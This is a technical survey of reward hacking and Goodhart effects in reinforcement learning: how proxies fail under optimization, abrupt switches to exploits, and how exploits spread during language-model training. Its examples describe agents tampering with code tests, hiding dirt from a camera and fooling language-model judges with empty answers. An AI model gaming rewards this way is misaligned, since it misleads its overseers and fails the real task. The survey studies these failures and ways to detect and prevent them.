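A proxy with too little information to be safe under full optimization can still be useful under weak optimization. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law. They consider an agent that optimizes the proxy under a KL penalty, starting from an even mixture of the best uninformed policies. Their proxy equals η times the true reward plus independent normal noise, so shrinking η can make the information in the proxy arbitrarily small.

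As the optimization pressure λ increases from zero, the expected true reward initially rises at a rate of η times the variance of true reward among the starting policies. If 90 percent of those policies are safe, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With η = 0.1, the chance of a safe outcome initially rises by about 0.009 per unit of λ. Some intermediate amount of optimization is therefore better than none, and also better than full optimization, which would be catastrophic.

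The proof covers only this kind of proxy. A proxy with systematic errors could do harm from the first step. The two ends also belong to the same curve only if the starting mixture includes the policy that the proxy ranks highest. It does if all policies look equally good in advance, as they do in the simple case.

These results describe only the two ends of the curve. The theorem assumes finitely many policies and outcomes, so the average goal changes smoothly with λ and can't jump, but it can still change slowly or very steeply.

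For an example of slow change, suppose policies' proxy scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a policy with score s has a goal value of 4s − s². Optimization at pressure λ moves the average score from 0 to λ and leaves the spread unchanged. The average goal value therefore changes by 4λ − λ², the same gradual rise and fall as in the earlier toy case. This holds until the agent runs out of policies with higher scores.

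As an example of a steep change, suppose one policy in a billion is catastrophic and scores one point higher on the proxy than the others, which all tie. The agent's chance of choosing it rises from 10 to 90 percent between λ = 18.5 and λ = 22.9. If only one policy in 10³⁰ is catastrophic, the same rise happens between λ = 66.9 and λ = 71.3. The transition is equally wide in both cases, but the rarer catastrophe comes after a much longer range of λ in which almost nothing goes wrong.

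## Why the best policy for a proxy can switch abruptly

In the last example, the shift to the catastrophic policy is steep but continuous, because the agent still gives every policy some probability. An agent that always picks the policy with the highest proxy score can switch all at once.

Suppose a coding agent earns its reward by passing tests, and it can either write a correct program or tamper with the tests. Writing a correct program has a proxy value and a true value of 1. Tampering has a true value of −1 and a proxy value c that rises as the agent gets better at tampering.

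| Proxy value of tampering, c | Strategy chosen | Proxy score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Honest | 1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | Honest | 1 | 1 |
| 1.01 | Tampering | 1.01 | −1 |
| 1.2 | Tampering | 1.2 | −1 |

The true reward jumps from 1 to −1 when c passes 1. The proxy score only has a kink there, because the agent switches exactly when the two strategies have the same proxy score. The true reward can jump because the strategies need not be equally good for the designer at that point.

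*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves a general version for agents that act over many steps. Let γ be the discount factor, the fraction of a reward's value that remains after a delay of one step. If no single reward changes by more than ε, the best achievable discounted total changes by at most ε/(1 − γ), or 100ε when γ is 0.99. But if two actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in the rewards can move the best policy from one to the other. Such a switch can also be desirable, and Xu gives the example of a small bonus for correct formatting, which can make a model switch abruptly to the desired format.

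Someone who watches only the proxy may therefore miss the switch. In the example, they would see a flat score start to climb, which looks like progress. If the honest strategy's score also rose, by 1 per unit of capability compared with 1.1 for tampering, the only sign of the switch would be a 10 percent increase in slope.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a language model trained on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 30, its proxy reward barely moved, from −0.350 to −0.342, while its accuracy fell from 50 to 44 percent. By step 45, the proxy reward had risen to −0.088 and accuracy had fallen to 33 percent. The test had only 84 questions, so the first drop in accuracy amounts to about five answers and could be chance. Three checkpoints are also too few to tell whether the model changed strategies abruptly or gradually.

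### Policies as points and rewards as directions

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric account of when optimizing a proxy starts to do harm. It represents each policy as a point, with one coordinate for each combination of state and action. The coordinate is how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later visits counting for less. The policy's total reward is the sum of each coordinate times the reward for that state and action. A reward function therefore defines a direction, and a policy gets more reward the further its point lies in that direction.

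With finitely many states and actions, the points representing all possible policies fill a polytope, a shape with flat faces. Its corners are policies that never randomize, and at least one corner is always optimal. Skalse and colleagues proved that nearly every proxy is hackable, which is true because if the proxy and the true reward point in different directions, some movement within the polytope increases one and decreases the other.

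Suppose a cleaning robot visits a kitchen and a workshop equally often. Let x be the share of kitchen visits on which it mops the floor, and y the share of workshop visits on which it hides dirt by sweeping it under a bench. The possible policies (x, y) fill a square. The true reward is x − y/2, but the proxy is x + y/2 because it comes from a camera that can't see under the bench.

The robot starts by acting at random and follows steepest ascent, which means it always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

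| Stage | x | y | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Meets the edge of the square | 1 | 0.75 | 1.375 | 0.625 |
| End | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

At first the robot mops more and hides more dirt, and both rewards rise. Once it mops on every kitchen visit, it can raise the proxy only by hiding more dirt, so the true reward falls. Both rewards have a kink at that point. For each unit of distance the policy moves, the true reward rises by 0.67 before the kink and falls by 0.5 after it, while the proxy's gain drops from 1.12 to 0.5. A developer who tracks how far the policy moves could notice the drop in the proxy's gain.

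If the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees and the starting point is inside the polytope, the first stretch of the path always raises the true reward. Each time the path meets a new boundary, it turns, and the true reward may then rise or fall. Karwowski and colleagues proved that the proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases along the path. The angle between the path and the proxy's direction therefore tends to widen, so the true reward is more likely to fall at later turns.

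### The critical angle

The true reward changes without a jump along any single path. A jump appears when one compares the best policies for slightly different proxies.

Suppose the camera's proxy starts as the true reward, x − y/2, and its direction gradually rotates toward x + y/2, which is 53 degrees away. At first, the best policy for the proxy is to always mop and never hide dirt, which earns a true reward of 1. After 27 degrees, the proxy depends only on x, so all policies that always mop are tied. With any further rotation, the best policy is to always mop and always hide dirt, and the true reward drops to 0.5. The switch happens at the critical angle, where the proxy's direction is perpendicular to an edge of the polytope. The coding agent switches for the same reason, because raising c rotates the proxy's direction until the two strategies tie.

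The critical angle therefore depends on the environment as well as the proxy. The size of the jump does too, because it can be large only if the tied corners are far apart. If the square were a polygon with a thousand short sides, the best policy would move around it in small steps, and the true reward would change almost smoothly.

### Why a softened policy has no jump

A softened policy favors higher-scoring strategies but doesn't always choose the highest-scoring one. The best policy under a KL penalty is softened. If the coding agent starts out using both strategies equally often, this policy chooses each with a probability proportional to exp(proxy value/α), where the temperature α equals 1/λ.

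| Proxy value of tampering, c | True reward, exact maximizer | Average true reward, α = 0.01 | Average true reward, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| 1.01 | −1 | −0.46 | −0.05 |
| 1.1 | −1 | −1.00 | −0.46 |
| 1.2 | −1 | −1.00 | −0.76 |

The softened policy changes gradually because it gives actions with nearly equal scores nearly equal probabilities. Tampering rises from 10 to 90 percent of choices over a range of 4.4α, so a higher temperature gives a slower change and an earlier warning. Softening also makes the agent sometimes tamper before tampering has the higher score. At α = 0.1 and c = 0.9, it does so 27 percent of the time.

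Xu proved that softening limits how much any policy can change when the rewards change. If no reward changes by more than ε, the share of probability that moves between actions in any state is at most ε/(2α(1 − γ)). In a one-step task with α = 0.1, changing the rewards by 0.01 can move at most 5 percent of the probability. But for an agent with γ = 0.99, the limit is a hundred times looser, and a change of 0.002 could in principle reverse the policy completely.

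### How often the true reward fell

Karwowski and colleagues tested how common these declines are in small simulated environments. Some were gridworlds, where an agent moves between squares toward a goal, including a version with a cliff it can slip off. Others were decision problems with random transitions between up to 512 states, or with states arranged as a tree. In each environment, they drew two reward functions at random, used one as the true reward, and made ten proxies by mixing in increasing amounts of the other. They then optimized each proxy with softened policies, lowering the temperature step by step.

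The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases. This figure counts every decline, however small or gradual, and small ones were much more common than large ones. It isn't an estimate of how often this happens in real systems, because designers don't choose proxies by mixing in random rewards.

In a separate set of random decision problems, proxies at a larger angle from the true reward tended to produce bigger drops and earlier peaks, as expected from the geometry. But the angle explained only 8 percent of the variation in the size of the drop and 12 percent of the variation in where the peak came. The number of states made no significant difference. The rest of the variation presumably depends largely on where the boundaries lie, which a developer can't tell from the proxy.

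### When to stop

Although the angle is a poor predictor of the peak, an upper limit on it is enough to avoid the decline. Suppose the developer knows that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy, and that the next step of training makes an angle φ with the proxy. In the worst case the true reward lies on the far side of the proxy, at an angle of φ + θ from the step. The step can lower the true reward only if φ + θ is more than 90 degrees, which is the same as cos φ < sin θ. Since the proxy gains cos φ times its own length per unit of distance, the rule is to stop when

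proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ × length of the proxy's direction.

Karwowski and colleagues proved that if the gain per unit of distance never increases, as under steepest ascent, this stopping point gives the best worst-case outcome of any point on the path. For the cleaning robot, θ is 53 degrees, so the bound is 0.8 × 1.12 = 0.89. The gain drops from 1.12 to 0.5 at the edge, which takes it below the bound, so the rule stops the robot there, where its true reward peaks.

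If the developer assumes too small an angle, the guarantee no longer holds. With an assumed angle of 20 degrees, the bound is only 0.38, so the robot continues to the corner and loses as much as it would with no rule. Assuming too large an angle is safe but may give up some reward. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle, for example from a sample of expert judgments.

In their experiments, where they had constructed both rewards and so knew the angle, the rule prevented every drop. But it also lost a lot of true reward, on average about 10 percent in the random decision problems, 20 percent in the trees, 30 to 41 percent in ordinary gridworlds and 44 percent in those with a cliff. Losses varied widely. In the random problems, half the runs lost about 0.1 percent or less, while the worst lost nearly everything.

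The rule can give up a lot of reward because it stops as soon as any possible true reward within the angle would fall, even if most would still rise. If the robot's proxy had been the true reward, stopping at the edge would have given up a sixth of the available gain. Among the runs where full optimization did cause a drop, the researchers' fitted line implies that stopping early helped on average only if the drop exceeded about a fifth of the range between the worst and best policies. The fit is loose, but it suggests that the rule makes sense mainly where a decline would be very harmful.

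A developer could also collect more feedback at the stopping point. Karwowski and colleagues proved that training ends at the best policy for the true reward if each round of feedback improves the proxy and the angle between the proxy and the true reward shrinks to zero.

### Related methods for large models

The exact method doesn't scale to large problems. A problem with 100 states and two actions has about 10^30 policies that never randomize. Even in the small experiments, the researchers had to approximate steepest ascent with softened policies. Work on large models has used related geometry instead.

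In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) also describe policies by their state-action frequencies. They measure the correlation r between proxy and true reward under a starting policy. They measure a new policy's distance from the starting policy by the square root of the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which penalizes large increases in rare behavior much more than KL divergence does. They prove that the new policy beats the starting policy on the true reward if its proxy gain, in standard deviations, is more than √(1 − r²) times that distance. Since r is the cosine of an angle, √(1 − r²) is the sine of that angle, so the condition is the same as in the stopping rule, with a different measure of distance and angle. A developer could estimate r by measuring the true reward on a sample of ordinary outputs.

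Laidlaw and colleagues turned this condition into a penalty and tested it on a language model, with a large reward model as the true reward. The starting policy scored 16.4, and training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.2. Training with the χ² penalty raised it to 16.9, compared with 16.8 for the usual KL penalty. The difference between the penalties is small, and the researchers used the true reward to pick the best strength for each. This experiment also couldn't test whether using state-action frequencies helps, because it treated each reply as a single action. The frequencies mattered more in a simulation of insulin treatment, where small changes in dosing add up. A penalty on changes in individual actions brought no improvement there, while a χ² penalty on the frequencies achieved most of the gain from training on the true reward.

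Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, looked for a shift in the direction in which training changes a model's parameters. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a loophole. The proxy reward reached about 0.9 within 50 steps. The true reward peaked at 0.505, then fell to zero by the end of the second pass through the data. Between steps 20 and 80, the main direction of the parameter changes turned further in this run than in a run without the loophole.

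The model was already exploiting the loophole by step 80, so the measurement doesn't show that the turn comes early enough to serve as a warning. Restricting training to directions learned from a few steps on clean data helped, and the true reward was still between 0.51 and 0.53 after two passes. Deng and colleagues call the study preliminary.

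## Phase transitions in reinforcement learning with misspecified rewards

In theory, an agent can switch abruptly from an honest strategy to an exploit. The best-known experimental evidence that this happens in real training comes from Pan and colleagues. Their results were mixed, but later papers often cite them as settled. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), for example, says the experiments showed that more capable agents exploit flawed rewards more effectively, with a phase transition at a capability threshold.

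### Four environments and nine flawed rewards

Pan and colleagues trained agents by reinforcement learning in four simulated environments. In traffic control, the agent sets the acceleration of a few autonomous cars among simulated human drivers. In a COVID simulation, it tightens, loosens or maintains a city's social-distancing rules. In a glucose simulation, it doses insulin for a patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth environment is Riverraid, an Atari game in which the agent flies a plane over a river and shoots enemies.

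Each environment had a true reward, and there were nine proxy rewards across the environments. Each proxy had one of three flaws. Suppose the goal in a traffic environment is short commutes and little hard acceleration. A proxy with the wrong weights includes both but gives acceleration too little weight. A proxy with the wrong concept rewards high average speed instead of short commutes. A proxy with the wrong scope measures speed on only part of the road.

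Pan and colleagues varied the agents' capability mainly by changing the number of parameters in the policy network, which ranged over two to four orders of magnitude depending on the environment. As networks grew, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases. The researchers called four of these declines phase transitions, all in the traffic and COVID simulations.

### The car that never merges

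In one traffic simulation, cars from an on-ramp merge onto a busy highway. The true reward favors short commutes, but the proxy is the average speed of all cars. Agents with small networks let their car merge, which slows the highway traffic a little. Agents with larger networks stop the car on the ramp, so the people in it never arrive. This raises the average speed because the highway traffic flows freely and only one car is stopped.

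Suppose 40 cars are driving along a kilometer of highway and one car is waiting to join them. If it merges, all 41 cars drive at 18 meters per second and the average commute is 56 seconds. If it stays on the ramp, the other 40 drive at 20 meters per second, so the average speed rises to 19.5 and their commutes take 50 seconds. After the stopped car has waited five minutes, the average commute for all 41 cars is 56 seconds, the same as if it had merged, but after an hour it is 137 seconds. The stopped car can raise the average commute without limit, but it can lower the average speed only so far because its speed can't fall below zero. The size of the drop in true reward therefore depends partly on how long the simulation runs.

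It is a little odd that the exploit appeared only with a larger network, since stopping a car is easier than merging one. A small network could presumably represent the exploit too. Network size may have affected which strategies training found rather than which were possible.

In the COVID simulation, the true reward balances public health, the economy and the political cost of restrictions. One proxy leaves out the political cost. With this proxy, agents with larger networks tighten the rules earlier, before many people are sick. This keeps both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, so the city does better on health and on the economy. The true reward drops because it penalizes restrictions the public sees no reason for. Some people would call this good policy, and whether it counts as a failure depends on how much weight political cost deserves, but the agents'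 strategy changes either way.

The glucose simulation had one proxy, which scored the patient's health risk, while the true reward was about keeping costs down. The true reward declined as networks grew, but Pan and colleagues found no phase transition, so their study includes both gradual and sudden declines.

### Finer control, better sensors and longer training

Pan and colleagues also tried three other ways of making an agent more capable. In traffic control, they rounded the agent's accelerations to multiples of a fixed step and then shrank the step, which gave the agent finer control. The proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. In the COVID simulation, they increased random testing so the agent had better information about infections. Again the proxy reward hardly changed, while the true reward fell slightly.

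In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues varied the length of training. The true reward favors staying alive while moving smoothly, and the proxy puts too little weight on smooth movement. Both rewards rose at first, but the true reward declined with further training. Yet they counted this proxy among the four that caused no misalignment, because the true reward did not fall as networks grew. Their finding that five of nine proxies caused misalignment is therefore about network size, and a proxy that causes none in larger networks can still cause it with longer training.

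The proxies seemed reasonable. The researchers took two versions of each of several agents, one from the first 1 percent of training and one with the highest proxy reward, and measured the correlation between proxy and true reward across 30 episodes for each version. The correlation was usually lower in the later version but still positive. It was negative only in the highway merge environment with average speed as the proxy.

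True reward can fall during optimization even if it correlates positively with proxy reward, because the correlation is measured across episodes of one policy, whereas optimization changes the policy. For example, an honest policy might have three episodes with proxy rewards of 1, 2 and 3 and true rewards of 5, 6 and 7. An exploiting policy might have proxy rewards of 4, 5 and 6 and true rewards of 1, 2 and 3. The correlation is perfect within each policy, but switching from the honest policy to the exploiting one raises the average proxy reward by 3 and lowers the average true reward by 4.

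### How sharp the transitions were

Pan and colleagues have good evidence that the agents' behavior changed qualitatively, since a car either merges or it doesn't. Their evidence that the true reward dropped sharply is weaker. They marked the transitions with a line on plots of reward against network size, but they gave no numerical rule for what counts as sharp and reported neither a statistical test for a break nor a finer sweep of network sizes around the line. Even with ten sizes spread evenly on a log scale over three orders of magnitude, each network would be about twice as large as the one before, and a steep but continuous decline could fit inside one doubling. The four transitions also come from only two simulators, so they aren't four independent confirmations.

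Chance differences between training runs can also make a gradual decline look sudden. Suppose every run ends with the car either merging or blocked, and the chance of blocking rises steadily from 10 percent in the smallest network to 90 percent in the largest. The average true reward over many runs would then decline steadily. But each run would have one outcome or the other, so a plot based on few runs per network size could easily show a jump.

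### A sweep with five runs per setting

The experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues offer a partial check, because they reused the traffic, COVID and glucose simulations and ran every setting five times. They kept the network size fixed and varied the strength of a penalty for departing from a base policy, which in traffic imitated human drivers. A weaker penalty means more optimization pressure. These are their traffic results for the χ² penalty on state-action frequencies, with true reward in thousands:

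| Penalty strength (× 10⁻⁵) | Median true reward | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −1.85 | 0.29 |
| 10 | −1.38 | 0.29 |
| 4 | −1.15 | 0.06 |
| 2 | −1.35 | 30.28 |
| 1 | −54.35 | 2.81 |
| 0.4 | −58.21 | 5.52 |
| 0.2 | −59.11 | 4.53 |

The base policy's true reward is −2.28. As the penalty weakens, the true reward first rises slightly above that, then collapses when the penalty is halved from 2 to 1. Laidlaw and colleagues tried six kinds of penalty in traffic, and for each one, weakening the penalty by a factor of 2 or 2.5 took the median true reward from better than −2.5 to worse than −40.

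The standard deviation of 30 just before the collapse is about what one would get if three of the five runs ended near −1 and the other two near −57. The average would then be about −23, not far from halfway down. Individual runs apparently ended with one strategy or the other, while the average over runs fell more gradually. A median exaggerates the suddenness because it changes only when most runs have switched.

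The underlying curve may not have a true jump, even where the collapse is steep. Under a KL penalty on actions, the ideal policy changes continuously with the strength of the penalty, yet the collapse was about as steep as the others. Either the ideal curve is very steep there, or training tends to get stuck in one strategy. The second explanation is plausible because all the runs started from the base policy, and training can't reinforce the exploit until the policy happens to sample it.

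In the glucose simulation, the result depended on what the χ² penalty applied to. The table shows the median true reward in thousands. The base policy scores −73, and the policy trained without a penalty scores −599.

| Penalty strength | Penalty on states visited | Penalty on actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | −54 | −86 |
| 0.01 | −73 | −85 |
| 0.005 | −110 | −77 |
| 0.0025 | −146 | −97 |
| 0.001 | −264 | −94 |
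| 0.0005 | −484 | −581 |

With a penalty on the states visited (here mainly the patient's glucose levels), the true reward gets worse each time the penalty is weakened. With a penalty on actions, the true reward barely changes over a 25-fold weakening, then collapses when the penalty is halved once more. The simulator, the proxy and the true reward are the same in both columns, so whether a failure is gradual or sudden depends partly on how the developer restrains the optimizer. In this case, penalizing states would have given the developer several warnings, while penalizing actions would have given almost none.

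This is not a replication of the 2022 glucose result, because the proxy and the goal are reversed. Pan and colleagues used health risk as the proxy and cost as the goal, while Laidlaw and colleagues used a proxy that emphasizes the cost of insulin and a true reward that measures health. Laidlaw and colleagues also tuned the training so that reward hacking would occur when there was no penalty, and they left out Riverraid, where larger networks had done no harm. The collapses they observed are useful for studying how such failures happen but not for estimating how common they are.

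### Larger language models

The original claim was based on network size, which none of these later experiments varied. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compared language models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, all trained to answer medical questions under the same weak judge. All three reached similar scores from that judge. The larger models scored higher with a reference panel of stronger judges, which stood in for the goal, so performance on that measure did not fall with size. Among the criteria that the weak judge newly credited during training, the share that the panel rejected grew at a comparable rate in all three models.

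No threshold appears in that range, but the range spans less than a factor of five, much narrower than in the 2022 experiments. Larger models also start out better at the task itself, which can raise the true reward even while they exploit the judge just as much. In the highway merge, by contrast, models had little left to gain from driving as intended.

### Repairing the reward

Other researchers have used the same simulators to test remedies. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, extended the approach that penalizes unusual state-action frequencies. They assume only that the true reward has a known correlation r with the proxy under a reference policy, and they train the agent to do well under the worst reward that fits this description. If P is the proxy gain in standard deviations and C is the χ² divergence from the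 reference policy, the gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is at least

rP − √(1 − r²) × √(C − P²).

With r = 0.8, P = 3 and C = 10, the guaranteed gain is 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.8, compared with about 1.4 from the earlier bound by Laidlaw and colleagues. If C is 25, both bounds are exactly zero. For any positive P, the two bounds are positive in the same cases, so the new one guarantees a larger improvement but doesn't let a developer trust any more policies. Neither bound covers behavior that the reference policy never shows, where the true reward could be arbitrarily bad. Liu and colleagues report better worst-case rewards than the earlier method in all five environments they tested.

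A developer can also correct the proxy. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, trained an agent on the flawed reward, compared its behavior with that of a reference policy, and used simulated human preferences between the two to learn a correction. The correction mainly lowers the reward for steps where the proxy reward is too high. The method then trains a new agent on the corrected reward and repeats the process. In experiments with three runs per environment, it needed fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch and matched or beat the alternatives by the end.

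Several of the competing methods improved and then got worse as they collected more preferences. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to small changes in the reward causing large changes in the policy's performance, as expected when an agent is near a tie between two strategies. They also trained agents for longer than usual on the repaired rewards. Performance stayed the same or improved in the traffic and COVID simulations, but eventually deteriorated in the glucose simulation, so the repair had only delayed overoptimization there.

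### Detecting a misaligned policy

Since a sharp transition might not be predictable from the reward curves, Pan and colleagues proposed looking at the policy itself. In their benchmark, Polynomaly, a detector receives a trusted policy, whose true reward is known to be acceptable, and an unknown policy. It has to judge whether the unknown policy is misaligned without seeing the true reward. Their baseline detectors flag the unknown policy if its action probabilities differ greatly from the trusted policy's.

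The detectors were scored by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen misaligned policy higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing would score 50 percent. The results ranged from about 45 to 89 percent depending on the task, and every detector fell below 60 percent on at least one task. No detector was reliable enough to use on a new task without first checking it against known failures.

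One difficulty is that a policy may differ from the trusted one because it is better. Small changes in dosing also add up in the glucose simulation, so a detector that compares actions step by step could rate two policies as similar even if one takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues proved a related limit for training. In general, a penalty based only on differences in actions can't guarantee that the true reward stays at or above the base policy's. Comparing the states that two policies reach would probably catch the glucose case, but it requires running the unknown policy, in a simulator or on a patient.

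## How a rare exploit spreads during training

Reinforcement learning can't reinforce an exploit that the policy never produces. Suppose the policy produces an exploit once in a million outputs, and each training step draws 256 outputs. After 300 steps, there is only about a 7 percent chance that the exploit has appeared even once. Once it appears and earns a high reward, training makes it a little more likely, so it appears and is rewarded more often. The exploit can therefore stay rare for most of a run and then quickly become common, even though the reward and the algorithm haven't changed.

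### The odds of the exploit under a KL penalty

The easiest case to calculate is the best policy under a KL penalty. As explained earlier, if the exploit scores A points more on the proxy than ordinary outputs, which all tie, its odds (its probability divided by that of everything else) are its starting odds times exp(λA). Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line:

log-odds = starting log-odds + λA.

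The table shows an exploit with a starting probability of one in a million and an advantage A of 1.

| λ | Log-odds | Share of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 5 | −8.8 | 0.015% |
| 10 | −3.8 | 2.2% |
| 11.6 | −2.2 | 10% |
| 13.8 | 0 | 50% |
| 16.0 | 2.2 | 90% |
| 20 | 6.2 | 99.8% |

The exploit's log-odds rise steadily, by 1 for every unit of λ. Its share seems to cross a threshold because it stays below 1 percent until λ reaches 9.2 and then takes only 4.4 units to climb from 10 to 90 percent. Making the exploit ten times rarer at the start would only delay each stage by 2.3 units. Doubling its advantage would halve both the delay and the length of the takeover.

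Since λ is 1/β, this also explains why the strength of the penalty can matter so much. Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the exploit's share of outputs from 2.2 to 99.8 percent. The rise from 10 to 90 percent takes a 1.4-fold reduction in the penalty, or a 1.2-fold reduction if the exploit starts at one in a trillion. The traffic runs collapsed when Laidlaw and colleagues weakened the penalty by a factor of 2 or 2.5, so a smooth curve could have produced a collapse that steep.

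The formula treats the policy as a mixture of two kinds of output, and training runs seem to fit that description. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) found that outputs using the exploit grew as a separate group while the rest changed little. That group eventually made up 26 percent of outputs where the exploit was flattery, 40 percent where it was length and 42 percent where it was gaming code tests.

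### Why training can take much longer

The formula gives the best policy for each λ but not how long training takes to find it. In plain policy gradient training, each update changes an action's score by the product of the learning rate, the action's probability, and the difference between its reward and the average reward (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020, *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*). The update for an action with a probability of one in a million is therefore scaled down by a factor of a million. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) attributes this to the policy generating its own training data. In supervised learning, someone else supplies the examples, so the model learns from them however rarely it would have produced them itself.

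If the policy chooses only between the exploit and ordinary outputs, the exploit's share p of outputs grows at a rate proportional to p²(1 − p)². One factor of p(1 − p) reflects how rarely the exploit earns rewards. The other arises because a change in log-odds barely moves a probability that is close to zero. While p is small, 1/p falls at a constant rate, so the wait for the exploit to become common is proportional to one over its starting probability. An exploit that starts at one in a million reaches only two in a million halfway through the wait, and one in 10,000 after 99 percent of it.

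Many developers now train language models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which draws several answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives growth equations for GRPO. If only the exploit earns a reward, the standard deviation is roughly √p while the exploit is rare, where p is the exploit's probability. Dividing by this small number makes each rare reward count for more, and the waiting time before the exploit becomes common is proportional to one over the square root of its starting probability.

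| Model of training | Time to 10% | Time to 50% | Time to 90% | If the exploit starts ten times rarer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy under a KL penalty, with λ as time | 11.6 | 13.8 | 16.0 | 2.3 units later |
| GRPO, only the exploit earns a reward | 1,995 | 2,000 | 2,005 | 3.2 times as long |
| Plain policy gradient | 1,000,013 | 1,000,027 | 1,000,040 | 10 times as long |

The rows use different units of time, so times can be compared only within a row. With plain policy gradient, the rise from 10 to 90 percent takes less than a thirty-thousandth of the total time, so it would look like a jump between checkpoints a thousand units apart. The equations average over infinitely many samples, so they leave out the wait for the exploit to first appear. Under any algorithm, that wait is inversely proportional to the exploit's starting probability, and an exploit that starts with zero probability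 never appears.

The delay can be longer when an honest solution earns almost as much as the exploit, because the exploit has only a small advantage once honest solutions dominate. In an example from Mei and colleagues, three actions have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, which could stand for an exploit, an honest solution and a failed attempt. If the policy starts with 5 percent on the exploit and 1 percent on the honest solution, it almost always chooses the exploit within 100 updates. If those percentages are swapped, the policy moves to the honest solution first and takes more than 7,000 updates to leave it, since the exploit's reward is only 0.1 higher.

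Whether an exploit spreads depends on whether it earns more reward, on average, than the model's other answers. In a model of training by Rad and colleagues, wrong answers die out if the checker accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones, and take over if it accepts wrong answers at a higher rate. When they corrupted the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model learning to program, its accuracy on held-out problems rose or fell as predicted. The eventual outcome therefore flips at the point where the two rates are equal, but training moves very slowly near that point, so a run of ordinary length could end before much has changed.

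Legitimate skills can also appear after a long plateau. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes models from two families that got almost no reward on programming problems for a long time and then improved abruptly. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves that when versions of a task differ greatly in difficulty, such plateaus can take up most of the training time. A sudden rise in reward can therefore come from a legitimate skill or an exploit, and someone has to look at what the model has started doing to tell which.

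### Which exploit spreads first, and when

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) directly tested the waiting-for-rewards account. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and used another language model to judge whether its answers were correct. Language-model judges sometimes accept answers with no content, such as a single symbol or an assurance that the answer is right. The researchers studied 14 kinds of these empty answers and seven judges.

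The study measured how often the model produced each kind of answer before reinforcement learning and how often the judge accepted it. An exploit's exposure is the product of these two rates and the 256 outputs per training step, which gives the number of rewards the exploit should earn per step at the start. If the model produces an exploit in 2 percent of outputs and the judge accepts half of them, its exposure is 2.56.

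An exploit took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the exploit with the highest exposure took hold first. The exploit that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs, and the one that the model produced most often came first in only two. The researchers dated onset to when successful use of an exploit had risen by at least five percentage points and stayed there at the next test. Doubling the exposure roughly halved the time to onset.

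Each exploit had earned between 234 and 804 rewards by onset. The earliest of these came at an average rate of only 1.2 to 2.6 times the exploit's starting rate, so the rate rose slowly for much of the period before onset. The timing also fits the equations, under which GRPO's waiting time is again inversely proportional to the starting probability if the standard deviation doesn't shrink with the exploit's share. It didn't shrink that way in these runs because ordinary answers also earned rewards.

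Lyu and colleagues had to plant the exploits by fine-tuning the model on examples. Before this, only 19 of 174,760 outputs contained any of the 14 kinds of exploit, so exposure was below 0.03 rewarded exploits per step, even with a judge that accepts everything. At that rate, earning 500 rewards would take about 17,000 steps. Three control runs without planted examples lasted 300 steps and showed no exploitation. A short experiment may therefore find no exploitation only because it stopped too early.

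Problem difficulty also mattered, because it changes an exploit's advantage. Early in training, the more vulnerable judges accepted about 20 percent of answers to hard problems and 60 to 70 percent of answers to easy ones. In a group of eight answers, an accepted exploit's advantage was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones. Exploits took hold only on hard problems, though the hard and easy sets also came from somewhat different sources.

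In two runs where the researchers made the reward reject the leading exploit, another exploit took hold only 10 and 20 steps later than the original had. In some other runs, a second exploit displaced the first because the judge accepted it more often. Exposure at the start of training doesn't predict these later takeovers because the first exploit has changed the average reward by then.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 training runs in which models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters learned to solve programming problems with a loophole in the tests. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the outputs exploit the loophole. Drawing more outputs per prompt led to earlier onset, presumably because rare exploits turned up sooner. Putting easy problems first also led to earlier onset, perhaps because the hard problems were then concentrated late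 in training, when few honest solutions competed with the exploit.

A higher starting rate did not always mean an earlier onset, and repeated runs of the same setup could differ considerably. This is compatible with Lyu and colleagues' result because they compared exploits competing within one run. Across runs, the order of the problems and the model's skill at solving them without exploits can affect the onset more than the starting rate does.

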